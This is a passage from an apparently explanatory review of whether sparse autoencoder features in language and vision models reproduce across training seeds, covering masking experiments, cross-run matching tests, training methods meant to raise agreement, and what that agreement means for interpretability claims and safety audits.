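The unstable latents are also mostly readable. The table covers 1,020 unstable latents and 6,547 stable ones. Assuming the researchers tried to explain the whole dictionary, roughly 64 percent of unstable latents and 77 percent of stable ones passed the 0.7 mark. The share of latents with a perfect score was about 4.5 times as high in the stable group, but this is a coarse measure because a perfect score means classifying just 14 passages correctly.

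A latent for "Tor" at the start of words looks trivial to a person, but a language model may need it because it has to assemble words from fragments. An explanation describes when a latent fires but not what it contributes. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that establishing a causal role requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on the model.

### Removing unstable latents

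*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tests this by masking, which means setting chosen latents to zero:

1. Choose N stable latents at random and, for a separate test, 4N unstable ones.
2. Run the SAE on text that it did not train on, set the chosen latents' activations to zero, and decode the rest.
3. Compare this reconstruction with the original activation.
4. Put the reconstruction in place of the activation at layer 7 of GPT-2, let the later layers run, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token.

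The third step uses explained variance:

EV(M) = 1 − mean‖h − ĥ₍₋M₎‖² / mean‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is an activation, h̄ is the average activation, and ĥ₍₋M₎ is the reconstruction without the latents in the set M. The researchers repeated the procedure with ten random draws for each N.

The experiment removed four unstable latents for each stable one because unstable latents fire less often, on 0.18 percent of tokens compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones. If it had removed equal numbers, the unstable latents could have looked unimportant only because less activity was removed. Four unstable latents fire about 1.6 times as often as one stable latent (4 × 0.18 / 0.44), but stable latents more often reach high strengths, so the comparison is only roughly balanced. The difference in number of firings makes it easier to find an effect of the unstable latents.

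Even so, masking the unstable latents changed explained variance only slightly, while masking far fewer stable ones reduced it much more. Removing many unstable latents also raised GPT-2's next-token loss only modestly, while removing far fewer stable ones raised it considerably more.

About 1,600 of the 16,384 latents are unstable and 8,550 are stable, so N cannot exceed about 400. At that limit, the test would remove nearly every unstable latent but less than 5 percent of the stable ones. Based on how often each group fires, about 3 of the 64 latents active on an average token are unstable and about 38 are stable. The unstable latents therefore make up a small part of the reconstruction, both individually and as a group.

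The same researchers built an SAE from latents that had recurred across runs and then trained it further. Some of its latents moved towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction, even if their contribution is small.

Stable latents were also much more likely than unstable ones to have a close match in an SAE trained on the next layer. The network may carry the stable features forward and drop the others. But the next layer's SAE comes from a separate training run, so a latent that other runs rarely find at its own layer would probably lack a match there even if the network kept the feature.

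### Replacing a latent with its match

Masking measures how much a latent contributes within its own SAE. Li asks whether a latent from another run would have the same effect, using networks that process images. Li removes one latent's contribution from a layer, lets the later layers run, and records the change Δ in the network's output. Li then does the same with the latent's one-to-one match from another seed, which gives a change Δ′. The error compares the two over 500 images:

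error = Σ‖Δ′ − Δ‖² / Σ‖Δ‖²

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which means the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first. If the match produces a change in exactly the same direction but half as large, the pair only just passes. If the two changes are equally large, they must point within about 29 degrees of each other.

Li trained five ReLU SAEs in each of three settings, two using DINOv2 and one using SigLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. Li then sampled 128 latents from each SAE and compared each latent with its match in each of the other four SAEs, which gives 2,560 pairs per setting.

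| Setting | Latents | Active per token | Encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 20% | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 52% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 79% | 70% |

The spread is easier to explain by comparison with a preliminary experiment on layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 latents, since each setting in the table changes one thing about that experiment. In it, 41 percent of pairs passed. Switching to SigLIP made almost no difference, halving the dictionary raised the share to 70 percent, and moving to layer 6 lowered it to 12 percent. However, the layer-6 SAEs were barely sparse, with 9 percent of their latents active on each token, so the low share may be due to that rather than to the layer itself.

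The tolerance affects the share less than the setting does. With a stricter tolerance of 0.1, the share fell from 12 to 7.5 percent at layer 6 and from 70 to 61 percent in the smaller dictionary at layer 11. With a looser tolerance of 0.5, it rose to 16 and 75 percent. Most pairs therefore either meet the stricter tolerance or fail even the looser one.

Even a pass rate of 12 percent is well above chance. Li trained SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, and none of the 3,200 pairs with these SAEs passed in any setting. Li also kept the trained SAEs but gave each latent another latent's match, and none of those 4,608 pairs passed. These are weak controls because they compare latents that have little in common.

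Latents that pass in one comparison tend to pass in others, so a core group recurs reliably, as in GPT-2. In the three settings, 50, 211 and 368 of the 640 sampled latents passed with their matches in all four other SAEs, and these latents account for 66 to 82 percent of all passing pairs. In the two settings with 6,144 latents, the core group reconstructed more of the activations than random groups of the same size in nine of the ten SAEs. In the setting with the smaller dictionary, it did so in only one of the five.

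The result for orphans is much more negative. In the three settings, only pairs with encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7 passed. Li then tried replacing a latent with several from the other SAE, in case that run had split the feature among them. One method added latents one at a time, up to eight, and the other fitted a weighted sum of all the latents in the other SAE. In the smaller dictionary, the first method raised the number of passing pairs from 1,790 to 1,795, and the second raised it to 1,852. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 poorly matched pairs, and even with the weighted sum, at most 11 of them passed.

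Two runs could still have learned different axes for the same space. Suppose one run has latents along the two axes of a plane, and another has a latent halfway between them. For an activation (x, y) with positive entries, the diagonal latent can contribute ((x + y)/2, (x + y)/2). A weighted sum of the first run's contributions has the form (ax, by), where a and b are fixed weights, so it cannot match the diagonal latent on all inputs, even though both runs cover the plane. Removing the whole plane might have the same effect in both runs, but Li removed only one latent at a time from the first SAE.

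Li's results also show that two latents can share a label and still behave differently. Li labelled a latent with an object category if that category covered at least half of the latent's activation on image patches. Few latents qualified, but in 29 of the 30 failing pairs where both latents had a label, the labels were the same. A researcher who relied on labels would have treated the two latents in each of those 29 pairs as interchangeable.

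What latents do may also take longer to converge across seeds than their directions. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* found that longer training made decoder directions more similar across seeds, while agreement in activations and functional tests lagged behind.

A claim about how a network treats a class of images may need less agreement between runs than a claim about one particular latent. *SALVE* (2025) studied how robust different image classes are to edits made through a sparse autoencoder, and repeated the analysis with ten autoencoders trained with different seeds and data orders. Each autoencoder learned a distinct set of latents, but some classes remained more robust than others.

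### Rare features that matter

The masking results are averages over many tokens, so they can hide a feature that rarely fires but has a large effect when it does. Suppose a latent fires only once in 100,000 tokens, but removing it raises the loss on that token by 5, a very large increase. The average loss rises by only 0.00005. Removing a latent that fires on 0.44 percent of tokens and raises the loss by just 0.02 each time adds 0.000088, nearly twice as much. If the first latent detects attempts to deceive the user and the second detects commas, the average ranks them in the wrong order of importance.

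Random selection adds to the problem, because one important latent among hundreds of trivial ones would hardly change the total. The masking test shows that unstable latents contribute little as a group, but not that each one is unimportant. Masking one latent at a time and measuring the loss only on the tokens where it fires would answer the objection more directly.

Li's test avoids part of this difficulty because it divides by the first latent's own effect, so a rare latent counts as much as a common one. But it measures only whether two latents are interchangeable, which doesn't show whether either is important. Every latent Li sampled was also active on at least 8 of the 500 scoring images, or 1.6 percent. Many latents in language models are active on a percentage of tokens that is thousands of times smaller.

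Rare features are a concern because the rarest latents matched worst across Song and colleagues' two Pythia runs, although some still matched well. The researchers warn that preferring consistent features could lead people to overlook rare ones, such as those for minority groups, languages with little training data, or infrequent behaviours. They did not check whether these kinds of features were less consistent.

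The consequences for a safety audit could be serious. A latent that reappears in 5 percent of runs has only about a 40 percent chance of appearing in at least one of ten further runs. If it were the only readable sign of a dangerous behaviour, most auditors would never see it. Another run might represent the same behaviour through different latents, but an auditor would have to recognise them.

There is little direct evidence on safety-relevant features. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes how researchers have used SAEs to locate refusal and to find features that fire on deception-related concepts. The closest evidence about reliability comes from Kissane and colleagues, who found that an SAE trained on general text captured the refusal direction much less well than one trained on chats, but they varied the training data rather than the seed.

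Refusal may also be an unusually easy case. *From Correlation to Cause* describes earlier work in which suppressing a single direction removed refusal from chat models. Researchers can find such a direction without an SAE, but only for behaviours they already know to look for. Missing latents matter most when researchers use an SAE to look for something unexpected.

None of these studies tested whether a latent with a known role in refusal or deception reappears under new seeds, or whether suppressing its counterpart in another run changes the model's behaviour in the same way. One could train several SAEs on the same chat data, identify the latents involved in refusal in each, and compare how often the model refuses when those latents are suppressed. Repeating the test with less and less refusal in the training data would show how rare a behaviour has to be before SAEs no longer reliably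 learn latents for it.

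## Can training make runs agree?

Each proposed method for making runs agree also tests why they disagree. If a better training procedure makes runs agree without making reconstruction worse, then ordinary training caused at least part of their disagreement.

High agreement between runs is weak evidence on its own because it is easy to produce. On layer 6 of DINOv2, Li's control SAEs, which had fixed random decoder directions, left 18.5 percent of the variation unexplained, compared with 10.5 percent for fully trained SAEs, despite using about twice as many active latents. Two such control SAEs with the same starting directions would agree perfectly, even though those directions don't depend on the network. Agreement achieved by a training method is good evidence only if the runs start from different dictionaries and nothing in the procedure forces them to stay similar.

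### A better code for each input

An SAE's one-step encoder can choose the wrong latents even when the dictionary is right. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, suggest that these mistakes also damage the dictionary, because training adjusts each direction according to the inputs on which its latent fires. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each activation x, it searches for the code f that minimises

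½‖x − Df − c‖² + λ Σ fᵢ, with every fᵢ at least 0

For each batch, ConSDL takes 30 steps towards the best code and then adjusts the dictionary. The penalty makes the strengths in f too small, so ConSDL keeps the latents it has selected and recomputes their strengths without it. ConSDL also penalises very similar latents that fire on the same input.

Choi and colleagues first tested ConSDL on 16 kinds of synthetic data, with 3,072 to 12,288 true features in 768 dimensions, and it recovered the features almost perfectly in every case. When all features were equally common, TopK SAEs matched the true directions at 0.98 with 3,072 features but at 0.18 with 12,288, barely above chance (about 0.16).

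The researchers also recomputed the codes of finished TopK SAEs without changing their dictionaries. This raised the correlation with the true codes from 0.86 to 0.95 in SAEs with 3,072 features, but the correlation stayed at 0.02 in those with 12,288. Better codes cannot make up for a bad dictionary, so they have to be used during training.

The next test used activations from GPT-2, Pythia 160M and two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, with three seeds for each setting. The seed changed the order of the data as well as the starting weights, which makes this a harder test than most earlier comparisons. ConSDL's matched directions had an average cosine of 0.84, compared with about 0.71 for the average of six other designs. The activations of matched latents had a correlation of 0.78, compared with about 0.57. Reconstruction was about as good as in the other designs. These are the results for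 CLIP with 12,288 latents:

| Design | Average matched cosine | Correlation of activations |
|---|---|---|
| ConSDL | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| iSAE | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| TopK | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| ReLU | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| BatchTopK | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Matryoshka | 0.27 | 0.18 |

The matching pursuit SAE chooses its latents one at a time, much like orthogonal matching pursuit. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* introduces the iSAE, which allows negative strengths so that one latent can replace two opposite ones. Training the iSAE also discourages dictionaries in which different codes give nearly the same activation.

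These results are the strongest evidence that ordinary training causes some of the disagreement. However, ConSDL is much slower than TopK. On an Nvidia H100 processor, training 12,288 latents on Pythia takes 10.45 microseconds per token with ConSDL and 1.05 with TopK. For 500 million tokens, that is about 87 minutes instead of 9, not counting the time to run the language model. Computing codes with the finished dictionary takes about 22 times as long as with TopK. Choi and colleagues tested only small models, so the gain may not carry over to models with billions of parameters.

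Their experiments also show that a worse dictionary can get a higher agreement score. Removing the penalty on similar latents raised agreement on CLIP from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 latents were then near-duplicates, compared with one in the full method. If both runs copy an easily found direction many times, every copy has a match in the other run, so the score counts the same direction repeatedly.

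Runs still disagree somewhat with ConSDL, since 0.84 is well below its nearly perfect results on synthetic data. Choi and colleagues suggest that real activations may contain more concepts than the synthetic data, with more unequal frequencies, or may not be sparse sums of directions.

The ConSDL result also conflicts with *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, where a five-step encoder reduced the error on real activations but made runs agree less. That encoder was still learned, whereas ConSDL solves for each code directly. Choi and colleagues compared their method only with the one-step iSAE, so it is unclear which difference matters.

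### Restricting the weights

A less compute-intensive approach keeps the encoder but limits what it can learn. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) take the dot product of each latent's encoder row e and decoder direction d. In ordinary SAEs, this product is near 1 for many latents but near 0 for a substantial group that tends to be hard to interpret.

To see why 1 is the right value, suppose that a single latent has to rebuild an activation by itself, with no bias. The activation must lie along d, so it equals s × d for some strength s. The encoder has to return s, which means that e · (s × d) = s and therefore e · d = 1. Aligned training enforces this for every latent. It learns an unrestricted list of numbers a and computes the encoder row from it:

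e = a + d × (1 − a · d) / ‖d‖²

If d is (1, 0) and a is (0.2, 0.5), then e is (1, 0.5). Training can still change the second entry, so the encoder can learn to ignore interference from other latents.

On Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, aligned training improved reconstruction and left almost no dead latents, whereas about 20 percent of latents were dead in ordinary ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents. In TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma, it also kept the decoder directions of different seeds closer together throughout training. These gains came without a trade-off, which again suggests that ordinary training misses better dictionaries. However, the runs used only 50 million tokens, and agreement is usually still rising at that point. Aligned training may therefore make runs agree sooner without raising the level of agreement they eventually reach.

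Jedryszek and Crook instead add a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights, which shrinks latents that contribute little to reconstruction. In TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M, the penalty raised the fraction of live latents shared between runs from under 2 percent to about 35 percent, as measured by Paulo and Belrose's strict rule.

Most of that rise comes from a smaller denominator, because the penalty eliminated about 90 percent of the latents. The number of shared latents roughly doubled, from about 330 (2 percent of the original dictionary) to about 600 (35 percent of the 1,699 latents still live with k = 40). Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mainly selects a smaller dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents to check.

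The SAEs trained without the penalty were also unusually inconsistent. Fewer than 10 percent of their latents had a counterpart, even when matched by decoder direction alone. Lim and colleagues, using the same language model, found that 64 percent of latents had a counterpart in both of two other runs. The penalty may therefore do little for SAEs that are already more consistent.

The surviving latents looked more useful for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations to change what the model writes. Steering succeeded in 13.0 percent of trials with the penalty and 6.3 percent without it. But the 13.0 percent figure excludes 115 of the 300 sampled latents because they had no valid explanation. Counting those as failures would lower it to 8.0 percent.

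### Putting latents in order

In an ordinary SAE, a latent's position means nothing. Wang and colleagues give it a meaning by training the first ℓ latents to reconstruct the activation without the rest, for many values of ℓ:

loss = average over ℓ of ‖x − c − (f₁d₁ + … + f_ℓd_ℓ)‖²

The first latent takes part in every one of these partial reconstructions and the last in very few, so a common feature reduces the loss most if it comes early. Wang and colleagues prove that if the spark condition holds and the features differ in frequency, the best solution is unique, including the order of the latents. Matryoshka SAEs use the same idea with only a few values of ℓ.

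The ordered loss produced the large improvement on synthetic data described earlier. On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents, ordered SAEs arranged their latents more consistently than Matryoshka SAEs did, and roughly the first thousand latents agreed better across seeds. But agreement over the whole dictionary was lower, and reconstruction was slightly worse. Matryoshka SAEs are also a weak baseline, since they were the least consistent design in Choi and colleagues' test on CLIP.

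A likely reason for the weak result is that late latents get little training. In the synthetic experiment, Wang and colleagues froze the early latents one after another so that training could concentrate on the later ones, but they did not do this on Gemma.

### Training runs together and pooling them

*Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes an early proposal, mutual feature regularization, which trains two SAEs in parallel and penalises them for learning different features. The reasoning is that a feature found by both runs is more likely to be real. The synthetic test used 512 features in 256 dimensions, with 36 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct size and k.

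The method improved on ordinary TopK SAEs, but it doubles the compute needed for training. Because the loss rewards two runs for agreeing, their agreement also no longer shows that they found the same features independently. A fair test would be to train several separate pairs and compare SAEs from different pairs.

Pooling avoids this problem by training the runs independently and combining them afterwards. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* collects the decoder directions from several GPT-2 SAEs and removes any that have a cosine of at least 0.7 with one already in the pool. It then estimates how often each remaining direction reappears across runs, initializes a new SAE's dictionary with the 16,384 most reliable ones, and trains that SAE briefly.

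Pooling a modest number of runs gave enough stable directions to fill almost all of the new dictionary. After the brief training, the SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and did about as well on a standard set of interpretability tests. An SAE built from the least reliable directions did much worse, and one built from randomly chosen directions fell in between.

A dictionary with few unstable latents reconstructs nearly as well as an ordinary one, so an ordinary run does not need its unstable latents to reconstruct well. Ordinary training produces them anyway, which counts against it. However, the further training moved some latents back towards less reliable directions, so the dictionary that training leads to is not quite the most reproducible one.

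Combining runs can also capture more features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* describes work by Gadgil and colleagues (2025), who combined SAEs from different seeds into ensembles. Simply joining five dictionaries would give a latent that appears in 60 percent of runs about a 99 percent chance of being included, but one that appears in 5 percent of runs only a 23 percent chance. The joined dictionary is also five times as large and full of duplicates, because it keeps every latent from every run, including those the runs share.

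Another way to combine runs is to carry latents from one to the next. Jedryszek and Crook describe a method by Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) that keeps the latents with the largest effect on the language model's predictions, freezes their encoder directions and retrains the rest. Only 197 of about 65,000 latents survived the repeated cycles. Because the frozen directions carry over from each cycle to the next, a latent's survival is better evidence that it is useful than that a fresh run would find it.

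### When runs agree because they start together

The remedy with the most impressive agreement turned out to have a flaw of this kind. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, wanted to stop decoder directions from pointing anywhere that the data do not. They require each direction to be a weighted average of real activations. Using every activation would be too expensive, so they first summarise the data with k-means, a method that sorts points into clusters and returns the centre of each. The dictionary is then

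D = WC + Λ

Here each row of C is a cluster centre, and each row of D is a decoder direction. The weights in each row of W are nonnegative and add up to 1, and Λ allows a small departure from the weighted average. On DINOv2, with 2,000 latents, the average matched cosine was 0.927, compared with 0.542 for TopK SAEs. Explained variance was almost the same, at 89.3 and 89.5 percent. These figures suggest that ordinary training causes most of the disagreement.

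Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that the archetypal runs never started apart. At the first step W simply copies the cluster centres into the dictionary and Λ is zero, so every run begins with the same decoder directions. To separate the effect of this start from that of the constraint, they gave ordinary TopK SAEs the same cluster centres as starting directions. The table shows agreement as the average matched cosine, which is 1 minus the distance they report:

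| SAE | DINOv2: agreement | DINOv2: explained variance | Pythia 160M: agreement | Pythia 160M: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.57 | 0.573 | 0.80 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | 0.76 | 0.542 | 0.83 | 0.758 |
| TopK, k-means start | 0.93 | 0.570 | 0.89 | 0.914 |

The shared start alone produced high agreement, and adding the archetypal constraint lowered it. In another experiment on Pythia, Brzozowski and Chung gave the archetypal SAEs different random starts and found that the constraint slowed convergence. After 50 million tokens, the average cosine between nearest neighbours had risen from about 0.12 to 0.65, while in ordinary TopK SAEs it reached 0.83.

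They also found a problem with the metric: activations often have a large average, and directions built from them all point partly towards it, which raises their cosine similarity. The points (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but once we subtract their average, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. In Pythia, the cluster centres had an average cosine of 0.36 with one another before centring and almost zero afterwards. Fel and colleagues report that they standardised their data, which would remove the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code, so it is unclear how much this affected the published scores.

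The critique rests on small experiments. The DINOv2 test used only images of rabbits, the Pythia test used one layer, and Brzozowski and Chung did not vary the settings and used the same cluster centres for all runs. If separate k-means runs on separate samples of data produced the same dictionary, the agreement would reflect something about the data. Without that test, a shared k-means start is a practical way to get a repeatable dictionary, but it doesn't show that the dictionary is the right one.

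*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky et al., 2024) reported matches between Gemma Scope SAEs on different layers, and a shared initialization probably inflated these matches too. If latent 500 starts with the same direction in two layers whose activations are similar, it may well end up with a similar role in both.

However, a shared seed does not guarantee a match, so it cannot explain the whole result. Although all these layers shared a seed, similarity declined with distance and remained significant for about five layers, and a language model judged almost none of the matches in the earliest layers to be the same feature. Retraining the SAEs of two neighbouring layers from different seeds would show how much the shared seed contributed.

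### Does agreement bring runs closer to the true features?

Even if a training method makes runs with different initialisations agree, it might do so only by narrowing the range of dictionaries they learn, without making the features more accurate. For example, a method that favours directions near common inputs could lead every run to learn the same blend of two features that often occur together. To detect this, researchers need data whose true features they already know.

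In Choi and colleagues' synthetic experiments, agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions across all designs and settings, and the correlation for codes was 0.99. These results are encouraging, but the settings ranged from easy to very hard, and nearly every design does well on easy data and badly on hard data, which alone would produce a high correlation. The features also occurred independently of one another, so little in the data would lead different runs to make the same blends.

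Comparing designs on one dataset is a stricter test, and agreement can be misleading there. In Wang and colleagues' synthetic data, one type of Matryoshka SAE recovered the true directions slightly better than the standard SAE (0.502 against 0.479) but agreed slightly less between seeds (0.538 against 0.572). Ordered latents improved both scores, but recovery rose by 0.34 and agreement by only 0.09, so judging the ordered SAE by agreement alone would miss most of its advantage.

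Fel and colleagues tested SAEs on a real vision model, using images whose contents they knew. Each image was a collage of four objects from a set of 9 to 20. They trained the SAEs on the model's activations, with exactly one latent for each object in the set, and then found the latent that best indicated whether each object was in the image. On DINOv2, the average accuracy was 95 percent for archetypal SAEs and 81 percent for TopK SAEs. A latent that never fires would score between 56 and 80 percent, so the TopK result is weak.

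K-means alone scored 77 percent, so clustering does not obviously explain the archetypal SAEs' success. The constraint may help separate known objects even though it doesn't make independent runs converge. Still, the researchers chose these objects as the variables, and the network may divide the images differently.

### Reading the network's own neurons

A more radical remedy is to do without the SAE. Neurons are part of the network, so two researchers who study the same network will find the same neurons. Cammarata, at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most neurons are understandable enough to make a separate dictionary unnecessary.

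Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model far larger than most of those in the seed studies. Three results support the proposal:

- Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent, so few neurons matter at any one time.
- Most neurons had a single role, or one role that accounted for nearly all of their effect.
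- Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages on which it fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

Some neurons did have several unrelated roles. Researchers also have to decide which activations are too weak to include and when two roles count as one, so two teams could still describe the same neuron differently. The method covers only the MLP layers, whereas many SAE studies examine the residual stream, which has no neurons.

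Neurons also depend on the network's seed. Bricken and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers and found that neurons matched less well between them than SAE features did. Those models were tiny, and nobody has repeated the comparison on networks as readable as those Cammarata describes.

The size of the network matters too. In Cammarata's image models, a small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one has separate neurons for different kinds of car. This resembles feature splitting in SAEs of different sizes, except that whoever trained the network chose the size.

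## What shared fraction would be reassuring?

No study of seed dependence gives a shared fraction above which researchers can trust an SAE's features. Researchers also disagree about whether there should be such a threshold.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space rather than a universal list of the features a model uses. They see feature discovery as a search for useful ways to divide the space into categories, which researchers can then divide further. On this view, two runs can divide the space differently without either being wrong, so a good SAE doesn't have to share any particular fraction of its features with another run.

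Song and colleagues think researchers should expect more, because their best SAEs reached an average matched cosine of about 0.80. They worry especially about circuits, which are groups of features whose interactions explain a behaviour. If the features change from run to run, any circuit built from them is suspect. They recommend reporting consistency whenever someone designs, benchmarks or shares an SAE. For a one-off study of a single model, they accept that longer training may be a better use of computing power than measuring consistency, provided the study lists the missing measurement as a limitation.

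The two positions are closer than they sound, because Song and colleagues agree that features from a single run can be useful for exploration. They ask for "sufficiently good stability" only where a claim concerns causes, safety or a canonical set of features. They say researchers must define this level numerically but don't propose a number, and their 0.80 shows only what stability is attainable.

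The common cutoffs are a cosine of 0.7 for counting two latents as a match and reappearance in 95 percent of runs for counting a latent as stable, but neither determines how many such latents a dictionary should have. Li chose the cosine thresholds that best predicted whether removing a latent and removing its match would have the same effect on a vision network, which were 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder. In three other settings, this rule was wrong for 57 to 86 of 2,560 pairs. The decoder threshold is far above the usual 0.7, but it still applies to single pairs and not to whole dictionaries.

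### High agreement can be misleading

Principal component analysis (PCA) has no random start, so repeated runs on the same data return the same directions, apart from their signs, unless the data vary equally along two of them.

Suppose a network stores two variables along the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and that their strengths vary independently with equal variance. The activations vary most along (0.89, 0.45), halfway between the two, and least along the perpendicular direction, (0.45, −0.89), so PCA returns these two directions. The first has an absolute cosine of 0.89 with each variable's direction, and the second 0.45. Repeated runs of PCA would have a PW-MCC of 1, although neither direction it returns is a true one and their average absolute cosine with the true directions is only 0.67.

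PCA directions agree across seeds because PCA requires them to be perpendicular and ordered by variance. Changing the data, rather than just the seed, can reveal this, as Peng and colleagues found when they compared principal components from different text collections.

SAEs also have built-in biases that are the same across seeds. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four SAE designs on synthetic activations generated from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were thousands of times more common than others. Each design had the correct dictionary size and sparsity and explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common.

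Given the frequencies in this experiment, the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all firings. An SAE can therefore reconstruct much of the data without finding most of the features. Two runs could agree on the common features and both miss the rare ones, and their high agreement would not reveal the omission.

Unequal frequencies are not the only cause of poor recovery. When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 while still explaining about 67 percent of the variance.

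*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail. It can change with the seed or the data, fit the system poorly, be one of several equally good explanations, or measure something other than what the researcher claims. Comparing seeds can reveal the first problem and sometimes the third. It can't reveal the fourth, which occurs if someone presents principal components as the network's variables.

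### Low agreement can be harmless

A claim about a space or an effect can hold even if individual latents don't recur across runs. In GPT-2, for example, the unstable latents came from a similar region in every run, even though their directions differed.

*PhysSAE* reports that a measure of causal localisation stayed stable across seeds of the underlying network, while the dictionaries of different SAE seeds agreed only weakly. Because the two results vary different seeds, they are only limited evidence that localisation stays stable when SAE dictionaries differ. A direct test would hold the network fixed, retrain the SAE with different seeds and measure localisation each time.

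Ghosh and colleagues found a similar contrast. Very few latents in their SAEs trained on 5 million tokens closely matched any in the reference SAE. Yet the single latent that best identified a known concept did so about as well in these SAEs as in the reference. Removing the latents tied to one class of text also affected that class, and spared the others, about as much as it did in the reference SAE.

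But such tasks may be too easy to show that an SAE has learned anything important. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 for identifying concepts from a few latents, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for making targeted edits.

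In one baseline, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. An SAE trained this way explained only 6 percent less variance than a fully trained one and was about as interpretable. Two such SAEs with different seeds could share almost no latents. At most 0.6 of each direction's length can come from training, so even if two latents learned exactly the same thing, the trained parts would contribute only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 to their cosine. Chance similarity would add a little, but rarely enough to reach the 0.7 needed to count as shared.

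The tests would also count nearly random directions as useful features, so they are a poor basis for concluding that useful features don't have to be reproducible. Anyone who relies on recurring effects needs a test that random directions fail. Li's removal test meets this standard, since no latent passed when its match came from an SAE with random decoder directions.

### Networks with random weights

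The dead salmon in the paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put one in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. The equivalent check for an SAE is to train it on a network that has learned nothing.

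Heap et al. did this with Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the original models and on versions with random weights. A language model explained 100 latents per SAE, and Heap et al. scored the explanations much as Paulo and Belrose did. In many settings, the scores for trained and random networks were similar, particularly in the largest model. In the smaller models, the trained networks scored more clearly above the random ones.

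As a further control, Heap et al. replaced the input for each token with fresh noise every time the token occurred, and scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the random networks did so well because they still pass on information about which token they received, and a latent that fires on one word is easy to explain.

Heap et al. did separate trained from random networks with a different measure, which captured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained networks, as one would expect if latents there respond to more abstract patterns, while latents in random networks continued to fire on one or a few tokens.

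Agreement between seeds also seems to distinguish trained networks from random ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that the group of stable features collapsed across a wide range of cosine cutoffs when GPT-2 had random weights. Explanation scores could still be high for the random network, so they would not have revealed that its weights were random.

The collapse is slightly puzzling because, if a random network preserves the identity of each token, separate runs ought to find the same single-word latents. One possible reason they don't is that each run merged or left out different words, since GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and these SAEs had only 16,384 latents. Training a much wider SAE on the random network would test this. If its latents were stable, agreement between seeds would be a less reliable sign of learning than it now appears.

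Randomising every weight is also a crude comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests alternatives that answer narrower questions, such as resetting a single block of the network or using a checkpoint from partway through training. If a latent is just as reproducible after a researcher resets the block that supposedly computes it, the block probably isn't responsible for it.

### What different uses require

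How much agreement is enough depends on the claim. The calculations below are illustrations based on published figures, with simplifying assumptions, and not measurements.

**A complete inventory.** This is the most demanding use. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then counting the marked fish in a second catch. If n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches and m is the number of fish in both, the estimated population is

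N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Paulo and Belrose's first two Pythia runs had 32,768 latents each and shared 42 percent, or about 13,760. Treating the runs as two samples in a capture-recapture estimate gives a total of N = 32,768² / 13,760, or about 78,000 latents. The two runs together contain about 52,000 different latents, which would leave about 26,000 that neither run found.

The formula assumes that every feature is equally likely to turn up in a run. If some are easier to find than others, the estimate is too low. Let qᵢ be the probability that feature i appears in a run. The expected size of a dictionary is then Σqᵢ and the expected overlap is Σqᵢ², so the estimate is approximately

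(Σqᵢ)² / Σqᵢ²

This estimate equals the true number of features only if every feature is equally likely to appear in a run. Suppose 10,000 features appear in every run and another 90,000 each appear in a tenth of runs. Each dictionary would have about 19,000 latents, and two dictionaries would share about 10,900. The estimate would then be 33,000, although there are 100,000 features.

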